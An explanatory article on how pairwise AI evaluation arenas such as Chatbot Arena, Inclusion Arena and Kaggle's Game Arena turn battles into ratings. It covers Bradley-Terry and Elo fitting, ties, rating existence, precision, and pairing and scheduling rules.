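# Pairing rules and rating integrity in pairwise evaluation arenas for AI systems

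## How a pairwise arena turns battles into ratings

A pairwise arena is a platform that rates AI systems by comparing them two at a time. In each comparison, called a battle, two systems respond to the same prompt or play each other at a game, and a voter, a judge or the result of the game determines which did better. The platform uses thousands of battles to calculate a numerical rating for each system, then ranks the systems by rating on a public leaderboard.

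The best-known arena for language models, Chatbot Arena, opened in spring 2023. University researchers working as LMSYS built it, and it later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on about 50 models by January 2024. They chose pairwise comparison because it is hard to hold that many people to one grading scale, while almost anyone can pick the better of two answers.

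### From prompt to verdict

A battle on Chatbot Arena starts when a user types a prompt of their own, since the site has no preset questions. The platform draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side without names. The user can keep chatting with both models before voting for the better one or pressing "tie" or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. Votes cast after that point don't affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model identify itself. These make up under 4% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

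The voter writes the prompt and gives the verdict. The provider, a company or person, decides which system to enter and supplies access to it. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let the provider of a public model choose the model's system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's own). The later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that provision. The platform picks the pairs, discards suspect votes, chooses the statistical model and lays out the leaderboard. It lists a public model only after at least 1,000 votes.

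A system controls only its answers. If a model refuses a prompt, the voter sees that answer refusal next to the other model's response and can judge the two like any other pair. In a declined pairing, one participant refuses or avoids the opponent, so the battle never takes place.

Arenas for agents work the same way but need more infrastructure. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for systems that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Two agents carry out the same task at the same time in identical, isolated desktops, and a judge watches replays of both runs without knowing which agent is which. Kovuru and Jannu build the arena they describe, and all their numbers come from stated inputs, simulations or invented examples. The paper is therefore useful for its formulas but not as evidence of how real agents perform.

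### The Bradley-Terry model

Raw win rates would make a poor leaderboard, because a model that had met weak opponents would look better than one that had met strong ones. Arena and CoArena both deal with this by estimating all strengths jointly, with the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Each system $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

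$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Nobody observes the strengths directly. The platform looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded verdicts most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. For each battle $b$ between $i$ and $j$, let $y_b$ be 1 if $i$ won and 0 if $j$ won, and let $p_b$ be the model's probability that $i$ wins. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

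$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_b \big[\,y_b\log p_b+(1-y_b)\log(1-p_b)\,\big]$$

The log-likelihood is the sum, over all battles, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed result, so a confident wrong prediction lowers it sharply. Setting its derivative to zero shows that, at the maximum, each system's predicted number of wins, added up over all its battles, must equal its actual number of wins. A system with hard opponents therefore needs fewer wins to reach a given rating.

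A five-agent example that Kovuru and Jannu invented for illustration shows this pooling. Agent A has 57 wins, 19 losses and 10 ties overall, and the fit gives it a 63% chance of beating the runner-up, B. In their direct matches, A has 12 wins, 8 losses and 4 ties, or 58% if each tie counts as half a win. The two percentages differ because the fit also uses A's and B's results against the other three agents. Pooling is efficient when real results follow the model, but it gives wrong estimates when they don't, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

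The basic formula can also include terms for biases in the votes. Since March 2026 Arena has been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count those votes. Arena found that voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that had produced the earlier part of the chat. It added a term for each bias to the regression to separate these effects from the models' ratings.

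Strengths in these units are awkward to read. Arenas stretch them onto the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

$$R_i = 1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i \approx 1000+173.7\,\theta_i$$

The rating scale is set so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. For any lead $D$, the expected share of wins is $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$. A 100-point lead therefore gives an expected share of $1/(1+10^{-0.25}) \approx 1/1.562$, or about 64%.

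| Rating lead | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A system with a 100-point lead still loses more than one battle in three. (In a post on extensions of the model, Arena describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and calls it cosmetic. A multiplier of 400 gives the Elo scale only if the coefficients are in base-10 logarithms; with the natural logarithms used above, it would turn a 400-point lead into odds of about 2.7 to 1.)

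The last step is to rank the systems by score. Chiang and colleagues define a system's rank as one plus the number of systems with a higher score. In a later announcement on its ranking method, Arena gives each model a unique rank by score and shows the range of ranks consistent with the confidence intervals beside it.

Anyone can run this fit with *Arena-Rank*, the open-source Python package behind LMArena's leaderboards. Its minimal example needs only columns for the first model, the second model and the winner. Run on a public set of votes, it ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 1124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth at 1061. On the Elo scale, that 63-point gap means Pro would beat Flash in about 59% of battles. Although outsiders can repeat the regression on the released votes, they can't confirm from those alone that the published scores were computed from the right votes, because LMArena releases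 only a fraction of its votes and keeps the data-cleaning steps separate from the rating code.

### Updating after each battle, or fitting them all at once

Chatbot Arena did not begin with this fit. At its launch in May 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, it used the sequential method that gave the Elo scale its name. After each battle, system A's rating moves by

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

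where $S_A$ is A's result (1, ½ or 0), $E_A$ is the share of wins that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Say A leads B by 100 points and $K$ is 32. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), about 11.5 points. If it loses, it drops 20.5. B moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The Elo update needs only the two current ratings. That suits chess, where officials around the world rate games as they come in and players improve or decline over the years. Kovuru and Jannu show that the update is a small step uphill on the Bradley-Terry likelihood for a single battle, so both methods estimate the same strengths. But the sequential rating also depends on $K$ and on the order in which battles arrive. A large $K$ makes ratings fluctuate, and a small one keeps a new system near its starting value for a long time. As a compromise, CoArena's live display shrinks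 $K$ from 48 towards 12 as an agent accumulates battles. A newcomer gains 24 points for beating an equally rated opponent, and an agent with 270 battles gains about 8.

LMSYS's Elo ratings varied considerably, and tuning $K$ did not fix the problem. Replaying the votes in 1,000 random orders steadied the scores but produced confidence intervals that were too wide. In December 2023, with 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to a Bradley-Terry fit over the whole history. The announcement, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains that Elo was a poor match because one platform holds every result, so ratings don't need to be updated incrementally, and because most models are static, so old battles are as informative as new ones.

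The assumption that models are static can fail, because companies sometimes change a hosted model without notice. LMSYS responded by splitting such models into dated versions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a surprisingly large gap. LMSYS could not rule out other causes, such as a change in who was voting, and brought the older version back to collect new votes against its successor.

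A full fit also makes corrections easier. Arena has changed which votes it counts several times. In July 2025 it cut down on repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of votes, and that September it began to drop voters with anomalous patterns. In July 2026 it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards. After each change, Arena only has to rerun the regression. A vote cannot be cleanly removed from a sequential rating, because every later update started from ratings that the vote had changed. For this reason, CoArena uses both methods. It shows judges the sequential rating changing as they vote and publishes the refitted ratings on its leaderboard.

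The case for Bradley-Terry is weaker against other modern rating systems than against sequential Elo. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), a University of Michigan article, tested several systems by ranking models on part of two sets of votes and comparing the rankings with win rates in the held-out votes. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had far more comparisons than others. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when comparisons were evenly distributed across models. Arena improved how it weights battles to correct for uneven comparisons in July 2025, the month the article appeared, so the finding may not apply to the current leaderboard.

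Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found smaller differences between the rating systems. They replayed three sets of arena votes in chronological order and predicted each battle from the ratings so far. Glicko-2, TrueSkill (a Bayesian system built for Xbox matchmaking) and a sequential version of Bradley-Terry scored within about half a percentage point of one another, and Elo typically scored 3.6 points lower. Sequential Bradley-Terry and Elo use the same formula apart from the step size and the weight of a draw, so the gap between them probably comes from tuning. The study did not test the full fit that Arena publishes.

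### Ties

In the data that Tang and colleagues used, 30 to 40% of battles were draws, so how ties are treated matters a good deal. When LMSYS moved to the Bradley-Terry fit, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which means setting $y_b$ to ½ in the log-likelihood. Kovuru and Jannu do the same, and they also count a verdict of "both unacceptable" as a tie, reasoning that it expresses no preference.

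Counting ties as half-wins pulls ratings together. If A and B meet 1,000 times, and A wins 400, B wins 200 and 400 are ties, A scores 60% under this rule, which is a lead of 70 rating points. Without the ties, A wins two thirds of the battles, which is a lead of 120. A lead published under the half-win rule therefore predicts a score in which ties count half, and understates how often the leader wins when the voter has a preference.

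Tang and colleagues argue that a draw mostly reflects the prompt, not equal ability in the two systems. When they excluded draws from rating updates, prediction improved by a relative 0.5 to 3% on average, even though the test still included draws. Excluding the same number of battles at random brought no such gain. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while closeness in rating barely predicted them. The gains are small, and the difficulty and objectivity labels came from GPT-4.1, on a sample of 3,000 battles. Still, the weak link between close ratings and draws casts doubt on the half-win rule, which treats every draw as a sign that the systems are nearly equal.

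Statisticians have long had ways to model ties. Rao and Kupper added a threshold for the difference between two competitors, below which a judge cannot tell them apart, and Davidson modeled the tendency to tie directly. Each approach adds one parameter, which an arena with this many ties could easily estimate. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) makes the same criticism, that the Elo system does not properly account for ties.

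### Fixing the zero point

Adding 200 points to every rating on a leaderboard changes no predicted win rate, because the rating model uses only the differences between ratings. *Polyrating* (2024) calls this shift-invariance and lists it among the limitations of current rating systems because it hinders comparison across tasks. The platform therefore has to choose a zero point for the scale. Chiang and colleagues fix the first model's coefficient at zero and measure the others from it; a system used this way is called the anchor. CoArena instead sets the average strength of its established agents to zero, and excludes newcomers from the average so that one unreliable early estimate does not shift every other rating.

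A rating of 1,400 in one arena therefore has no defined relation to 1,400 in another. Ratings can also change without any change in the systems. In the five-agent example above, the ratings average 1,000 and the weakest agent is rated 877. If the platform instead set the average of the other four to 1,000, each of their ratings would drop by about 31 points, but the differences between them would stay the same.

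The choice also affects the error bars. An anchor has no uncertainty because its rating is fixed, and the interval around any other system's rating measures uncertainty in its distance from the anchor. If a platform doesn't remove the arbitrary shift from its calculation, the intervals are meaningless. Kovuru and Jannu calculate that, with their settings, such an interval would be thousands of points wide.

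### When ratings exist at all

Some sets of results don't produce finite ratings. Suppose A has beaten B in all ten of their battles and neither has faced anyone else. The probability of ten straight wins is 39% if A leads by 400 points, 91% if it leads by 800, and 99% if it leads by 1,200. The probability keeps rising with the lead, so no finite lead fits the results best. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the symptom as estimated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

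In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite and unique ratings to exist once the zero point is set. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) states it using a graph with a point for each system and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each battle. Such ratings exist if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every system can reach every other by a chain of wins. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat D, then A reaches D even if the two have never met, but another chain must lead back from D to A.

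The fit can fail in two ways. If the systems fall into two groups that have never met, the fit can rank the systems within each group but cannot estimate the distance between the groups. If the groups have met but one side won every time, the graph is connected but the estimated distance is infinite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses this second case because it means that a platform needs the results as well as the schedule of pairings to check the condition. Under the half-win rule, one tie between the groups fixes the problem because it adds an arrow in each direction.

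New arenas often break the condition, according to Kovuru and Jannu, because the estimate for any agent that has not yet lost, or not yet won, goes to infinity. CoArena keeps every rating finite by subtracting a small penalty for large strengths from the likelihood. An unbeaten agent's rating reflects this penalty rather than the data, so CoArena withholds the fitted value until the agent has 30 rated battles. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes makes an unbeaten record unlikely.

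### How much 1,000 battles can settle

Meeting Ford's condition guarantees that ratings exist and does nothing to make them precise. For the simplest case, take two systems that play only each other, $n$ times, with true win probability $p$. Each decisive battle carries $p(1-p)$ units of information about the difference in strength, and the standard error of the estimated difference is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Between equals $p$ is ½ and this becomes $2/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying by 173.7 puts it on the Elo scale:

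$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

After 1,000 battles between evenly matched systems, the standard error is 11 points and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 22. After 100 battles, the interval is plus or minus 68. Halving the interval takes four times as many battles, so an interval of plus or minus 5 points would need more than 18,000. When one side wins 90% of the time, each battle provides 0.09 units of information, compared with 0.25 for an even match, and the standard error after 1,000 battles is 18 points. This is one reason platforms adjust the pairing probabilities, each pair's chance of meeting, in favour of close matches.

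A new model in a real arena faces dozens of opponents, but the formula is still a fair guide if those opponents are about as strong as the new model and their ratings are already well measured. In LMArena's sample output, the interval is plus or minus 6.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and plus or minus 16 for an earlier preview of the same model.

The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but one person may cast many votes, all shaped by the same tastes. CoArena therefore groups votes by judge when it computes its intervals, and publishes intervals only if there are more judges than agents. If three people had cast all 211 votes in the five-agent example, it would have published no intervals.

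## How arenas choose which systems meet

Votes and games take time or money, and some pairings yield far more information than others. A battle that one system wins with probability $p$ yields information $p(1-p)$. This falls from 0.25 for evenly matched systems to about 0.083 at a 400-point rating gap, so about three battles at that gap yield as much information as one even match.

| Rating gap | Stronger side's share of wins | Information per battle | Battles needed to equal one even match |
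|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.083 | 3.0 |
| 600 | 96.9% | 0.030 | 8.4 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 25.5 |

The best opponents are fairly close in rating, but not necessarily the closest available. These numbers alone would favour matching every system with its nearest neighbour, but errors accumulate when a large gap is measured in many small steps. Suppose an arena uses 1,000 battles to measure an 800-point gap. If the two systems play only each other, the standard error is about 55 points. If each plays 500 battles against a system halfway between them, the error falls to 38. With seven systems in between, 100 points apart, and 125 battles for each neighbouring pair, it rises to 92.

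Nobody knows the true differences in strength between systems in advance. A rule that pairs closely matched systems therefore has to rely on current ratings, and a new system has none.

### Random draws, and Arena's exceptions

The simplest pairing rule is to draw two active systems at random, with every pair equally likely. This rule needs no ratings, so it works from the first day, and a system's results do not affect which opponent it meets next.

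Random pairing also uses votes inefficiently. In a field spread evenly over 1,000 rating points, the average random battle carries 0.13 units of information, little more than half as much as an even match. Fifty systems form 1,225 pairs, so 50,000 votes average about 41 per pair. A rating difference estimated from one pair's votes alone then has a standard error of more than 50 points, even if the two systems are equal. Random pairing still gives usable ratings because the fit pools each system's results against all its opponents.

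Arena draws models uniformly at random, with some exceptions. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, at least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. The rest can include an unreleased model, which Arena tests for its provider under an anonymous label. Two unreleased models therefore never meet, and a provider testing two of them can compare them only through their results against public models.

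The policy describes the sampling probability among public models as "typically uniform", with increases for new and leading models. The extra battles give new models a rating sooner. If 50 models are sampled uniformly, each appears in 4% of battles, so a model needs about 25,000 battles across the site to reach Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, or about 12,500 if its probability is doubled.

Arena also shows leading models more often, for a less statistical reason. It cites user experience as well as accuracy, and visitors presumably like to see the strongest models often. The policy doesn't specify how large any of these increases are, so outsiders can't calculate the pairing probabilities from it. Arena claims that reweighting in the regression keeps the scores unbiased whatever pairing probabilities it chooses.

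### Sampling where the uncertainty shrinks most

Adaptive pairing for language models goes back at least to the 2024 paper in which Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS described Chatbot Arena. The platform was already concentrating votes on models of similar strength. The paper added an explicit formula for the pairing probability of a pair $a$ at time $t$:

$$P_t(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,aa}}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,aa}}{n_a+1}}$$

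Here $n_a$ is the number of battles the pair has had so far, and $\hat\Sigma_{t,aa}$ is the estimated variance used in the confidence interval for its win rate. The first term is proportional to the current width of that interval, and the second to its width after one more battle. The pairs whose intervals would shrink most are therefore the most likely to be chosen. At equal variance, a pair with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400.

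To test the adaptive rule, LMSYS fitted ratings to 213,576 real votes and then simulated new votes from those ratings. Estimating the full table of pairwise win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 battles with adaptive pairing and 6,800 with random pairing. Adaptive pairing saved little when estimating the ratings themselves, where a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 battles instead of 17,200.

The difference makes sense because the formula targets each pair's win rate. Only battles between A and B directly measure how often A beats B, while a system's rating uses all of its battles. A platform that publishes only ratings therefore gains about 5% from the rule, at least when votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, which was used to generate the simulated votes.

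The formula also gives no finite value for a pair that has never met, so the platform needs another way to schedule each pair's first meeting. The confidence intervals that LMSYS derives for win rates are valid only if every pair's pairing probability stays above some fixed minimum, so the platform cannot drop lopsided pairs altogether. Arena's 2026 policy contains no such formula.

### Placement matches and close opponents

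In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that drops lopsided pairs. It inserts comparisons between models into ordinary conversations in two apps, one for chatting with AI characters and one offering AI tools for everyday problems. By July 2025 it had 501,003 usable comparisons among 49 models. Wang and colleagues were motivated partly by uneven sampling on Chatbot Arena, which they argue left some models with too few comparisons.

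A new model first plays placement matches, which find its level by binary search over the ranked list of existing models. The platform gives the new model a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the list. If the new model does better, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. The search stops when the new model's win rate is close to 50% or when fewer than three models remain.

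With 48 models on the list, the search takes about five rounds. The platform then calculates a provisional rating from the last opponent's rating and the newcomer's win rate against that opponent. A newcomer that wins 60% of its battles against a model rated 1,200 starts at 1,270.

A binary search is quick but can easily go wrong, because each decision depends on a few battles against one opponent. If each round has 20 battles, a newcomer that is 50 points stronger than the middle model still has a 19% chance of winning fewer than half of them, which can send the search into the wrong half of the rankings.

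After placement, a rule called proximity sampling takes over. It uses the current ratings, a table of how often each pair has met, and a threshold $h$. Two models are neighbours if their ratings differ by less than $h$; a model with too few neighbours gets the closest ones available. The platform then draws a battle in two steps:

1. It finds the smallest number of battles that each model has had with any of its neighbours, and draws the first model with a weight that falls as this number rises. Models with a neglected neighbour come up more often.
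2. It draws the opponent from the first model's neighbours, with probability proportional to $e^{-m/\tau}$, where $m$ is the number of times the two have met and $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favours neglected pairs. If $\tau$ is 10, for instance, a neighbour with 40 earlier meetings is about seven times as likely to come up as one with 60.

Sometimes the app shows three answers instead of two. The third model must be a neighbour of the other two, and the model the user chooses gets two wins.

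Wang and colleagues tested different thresholds by simulating 100 models spread over 1,000 rating points. The estimated ratings were closest to the true ones at a threshold of about 150. Smaller thresholds left the comparison graph too weakly connected, and larger ones brought back the uninformative battles. This is the same trade-off as in the 800-point example.

In a related calculation, proximity sampling cut the total variance of the ratings by 37% compared with random pairing when there were 10,000 battles, and by 32% when there were a million. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of battles, random pairing would need about 59% more battles to match proximity sampling in the smaller case and 46% more in the larger. These figures also assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds. That assumption matters more under proximity sampling than under random pairing, because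 the estimated gap between a top model and a bottom one depends almost entirely on chains of battles through the models in between.

The live platform follows the rule less strictly than the simulation does. For about the first two weeks it paired models at random because it had no ratings to work from. When a model's API fails, Qwen2.5-Max answers in its place, so Qwen2.5-Max has accumulated battles against models rated well above or below it. The platform also deletes comparisons in which a model declined to answer, so refusing doesn't lower a model's rating on Inclusion Arena, whereas a voter on Chatbot Arena can count a refusal as a loss.

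Close matching helps some arenas more than others. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for speech models, also pairs models with similar Elo ratings to make better use of its human evaluators. But its overall ratings from human votes run only from 938 to 1,049. If those ratings are right, even a battle between the top and bottom systems would carry about 0.23 units of information, so random pairing would have lost little information. The true gaps may be wider, because every system started at 1,000 and a win over an equal opponent added only two points.

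### Round-robins and ladders

In a round-robin, every system plays every other a fixed number of times, so the results can't influence the schedule. The arena gets a direct record for every pair, including the lopsided ones, and can check whether those records follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The drawback is that the number of battles grows with the square of the number of systems. At 40 battles per pair, 18 systems need 6,120 battles and 39 systems need 29,640. A fortieth system would add another 1,560, many of them against much stronger or weaker opponents.

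Programming contests often use a ladder instead, where entrants mostly play opponents near them on the leaderboard. CodinGame's *Multiplayer Contests Ranking System*, an undated forum post, describes the ladder for Platinum Rift, a contest in which contestants submit programs that play a game against each other. A new program first plays ten matches against opponents from the whole leaderboard. CodinGame then estimates its skill with TrueSkill and places it at that estimate minus three times the uncertainty. After ten matches the uncertainty is still very large, so the program usually starts lower than its skill warrants.

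The program then plays 100 matches against opponents ranked from ten places above it to five places below. The site recalculates the program's rank after each match. This range suits a program that starts too low, since most of its opponents are ranked above it. But because the range is counted in places, it can cover only a few rating points where the leaderboard is crowded and many more where programs are far apart.

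CodinGame admitted that 100 matches were too few and said it had no time to raise the number during the contest. It promised each of the top 100 players 200 more matches at the end. When a program meets an opponent from the top 15, the site replays the match five times with new random seeds, so that one lucky result counts for less. Once a program has finished its matches, it plays again only when someone else's new program meets it on the way up, so the amount of evidence about a program depends partly on its rivals' submissions.

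### Game Arena's scheduler

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that starts as a round-robin and cancels battles that are no longer needed. The rule schedules matches in Game Arena, a platform on the data-science site Kaggle where language models play each other at ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game. In November 2026 the leaderboard covered 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The paper comes from Kaggle and Google DeepMind. Google owns Kaggle, so it runs the arena and also enters models in it.

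The scheduler runs about every four minutes and handles each game separately. Each pair of models begins with a target number of battles in each order of play, because moving first can matter a lot. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. The target $T$ is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and bargaining, and 100 in poker. Since every pair plays in both orders, the cap for a pair is $2T$ battles.

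On each run, the scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished battles, with ties as half-wins and a small penalty that keeps every rating finite. It then works out how sure it can be about which of two models is stronger. Let $d_{ij}$ be the estimated difference in strength between models $i$ and $j$, and $V_{ij}$ the approximate variance of that estimate. The confidence for the pair is

$$q_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|d_{ij}|}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}}\right)$$

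where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In words, the scheduler counts how many standard errors the leader is ahead and converts that into a number between 0.5 and 1. A lead of 60 rating points with a standard error of 29 is just over two standard errors, which gives a $q$ of 0.98. A pair that has never met gets 0.5, whatever its members have done against others, so every new pair starts with its full target.

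A cubic formula then reduces the target:

$$T^{\text{eff}}_{ij}=\left\lfloor\left(1-x^3\right)T\right\rfloor,\qquad x=\frac{q_{ij}-0.95}{0.05}$$

If $q$ is below 0.95, $x$ is zero and the target doesn't change. The brackets mean rounding down. For a $q$ of 0.98, $x$ is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 and its cube is 0.216, so the pair keeps 78.4% of its target. With a target of 100, that rounds down to 78 battles. If the pair already has 60, the scheduler requests 18 more, and it requests none once the pair has at least 78.

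| Confidence $q$ | Battles kept out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | 100 |
| 0.96 | 99 |
| 0.97 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 48 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Because of the cube, the target falls slowly at first. At a confidence of 0.975, a pair still keeps seven eighths of its battles, and most of the cut comes after 0.98. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again and the battles resume. For games where the order of play matters, the scheduler also completes any half-finished pair of mirrored battles, in which the two models swap places under the same random starting conditions.

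The scheduler only decides when to stop a pairing and doesn't choose the most informative battle. Two nearly equal models will usually play to their cap without settling which is better. On Game Arena, pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6% of their cap, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

Checking so often carries a risk, because a lucky run can push a pair's $q$ past 0.95 and cut its remaining battles before the luck evens out. Plomecka and colleagues treat $q$ as a scheduling signal and don't claim it is an accurate probability. In their simulations, 99.87% of the pairs above 0.95 were in the right order. That is reassuring about the repeated checks, though the simulated results came from a Bradley-Terry model much like the one the scheduler fits.

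### What the scheduler saved

Game Arena played 147,015 battles, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 it would have played if every scheduled pair had reached its cap. At API prices, the battles cost about $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Poker accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending because each poker battle lasts 100 hands.

| Game | Cap per pair | Rating gap, first to last | Played | Under uniform caps | Saved |
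|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 | 1,648 | 8,838 | 28,440 | 68.9% |
| Four in a Row | 80 | 995 | 15,256 | 55,920 | 72.7% |
| Poker | 200 | 439 | 29,932 | 75,600 | 60.4% |
| Bargaining | 80 | 317 | 28,326 | 57,200 | 50.5% |
| Word Association (teams) | 40 | 706 | 9,612 | 24,960 | 61.5% |
| Coin Game (teams) | 40 | 514 | 11,319 | 28,320 | 60.0% |
| All ten games | | | 147,015 | 384,200 | 61.7% |

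Among these games, the saving depends heavily on how far apart the models are. Chess ratings span more than 1,600 points, so many pairs are lopsided and stop early. Bargaining ratings span about 300, and nearly half of the possible battles were still needed. The saving also depends on the caps, which are operational choices not based on a statistical calculation. A higher cap would have raised the baseline and made the same scheduler appear to save more. However, the baseline leaves out 293 pair-and-game combinations that were never played because one of the models had been retired. Including them would raise the saving to 63.1%.

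A counting error inflates the figures for the two team games, in which two copies of one model play against two copies of another. The scheduler compared every player on one team with every player on the other, so it recorded each battle as four results. This roughly halves the standard error. A lead of 1.3 standard errors should give a $q$ of 0.90, and the pair should keep its full target. The error turns that lead into one of about 2.6 standard errors, which raises $q$ to 0.995, and the pair keeps only 25 battles out of 100.

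In simulations of the two games, using one result per battle reduced the saving from 79.6% to 69.2% in Word Association and from 75.6% to 62.8% in Coin Game. It also reduced wrong orderings among the pairs that the scheduler was confident about, from 1.68% to 0.26% in Word Association. The published ratings count each team battle once, so the error affected which battles took place but not how much each one counts.

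The other eight games saved 61.9%, so the overall result doesn't depend on the mistake. Even if a correct scheduler had played every team pair to its cap, the ten games together would still have saved 53.3%. Plomecka and colleagues estimate the corrected figure at about 58.9%, but they haven't rerun the team games to check.

The rule also reduced the number of battles needed to add models. Between the first release, which had 23 models, and November, 16 new models needed 81,636 battles, 63.4% fewer than under uniform caps. This figure includes team games. The 15 unchanged models needed only 2,081 new battles among themselves, and none moved more than one place relative to the others.

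### Checking it against a full round-robin

A saving is useful only if it preserves the ranking. Kaggle had one complete set of games to test this on, a chess tournament held between December 2025 and May 2026 in which 18 models each played every opponent 40 times, for a total of 6,120 battles. Plomecka and colleagues replayed the tournament, letting the scheduler choose which models met. Each time it requested a round between two models, it received the next recorded games between them. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games.

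The scheduler stopped after 1,462 battles on average. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.978 with the full tournament's ranking, where tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Spreading the same number of battles evenly over all pairs gave a tau of 0.959, and that method needed 60% of the tournament's battles to match the scheduler.

| Chess replay, 1,462 of 6,120 battles | Scheduler | Even spreading |
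|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with the full tournament | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Pairs within 40 points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same top five | 100% of replays | 54.5% of replays |
| Typical error in the ratings | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

Most of the benefit comes from simply using fewer battles, since an even spread of the same size already ordered 97.9% of pairs correctly. Out of 153 pairs, the scheduler got about 1.7 wrong on average and the even spread about 3.2. The roughly 1.5 additional pairs that the scheduler ordered correctly came from close matches, where it had concentrated its battles, and this improvement matters to anyone reading the top of the list. The scheduler's ratings were no more accurate, so this replay gives no reason to prefer it to an even spread of the same size for measuring how far apart two models are.

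The scheduler also did no better than even spreading at identifying the winner. In the full tournament, the top two models finished 6.7 points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67, so 6,120 battles were not enough to tell which was better. The scheduler reversed their order in 77.5% of the replays, while spreading battles evenly reversed it in 47.0%.

Plomecka and colleagues also simulated tournaments in which they set the models' true strengths, to measure how much accuracy was lost by skipping battles. With 50 models, the scheduler used 11,625 battles and put 97.7% of pairs in the right order, while a full round-robin used 49,000 and got 98.6% right. The scheduler therefore used 76% fewer battles but misordered about 12 more of the 1,225 pairs. With ten models, it used only 62% fewer battles, because each pair had fewer shared opponents whose results could help determine its order.

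According to the paper, the cubic rule and the targets are heuristics that don't come from a formal calculation of the best design. The scheduler treats each game separately, so it can't move battles from a game where the ranking is clear to one where it isn't. Chess is the only game in which the scheduler's ranking has been compared with one from a full round-robin of recorded games. Playing the skipped battles in all ten games would cost another $2.37 million.

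## When the choice of pairs changes the ratings

A pairing rule that reduces the number of battles needed also samples some pairs far more often than others. This unevenness affects only the precision of the ratings if real results follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, it shifts the ratings themselves, and running more battles doesn't remove the shift.

### Uneven pairing when the model is true

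Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true, with real strengths $\theta^*$. Write $\sigma(u)$ for the win probability that the model gives a system with a lead of $u$ in strength. Whichever pair $(i,j)$ the arena picks next, the result $y$ matches the prediction on average:

$$E\big[\,y-\sigma(\theta^*_i-\theta^*_j)\;\big|\;\text{past results, pair }(i,j)\,\big]=0$$

The fit chooses strengths that make predicted wins equal actual wins. At the true strengths, the two match on average however many times A meets B. Extra battles between A and B make the estimate of their gap more precise without pushing it in either direction. The comparison graph must still be connected, and the choice of pair must carry no information about the coming result. An arena would break the second condition if it sent A and B mainly prompts that A handles well.

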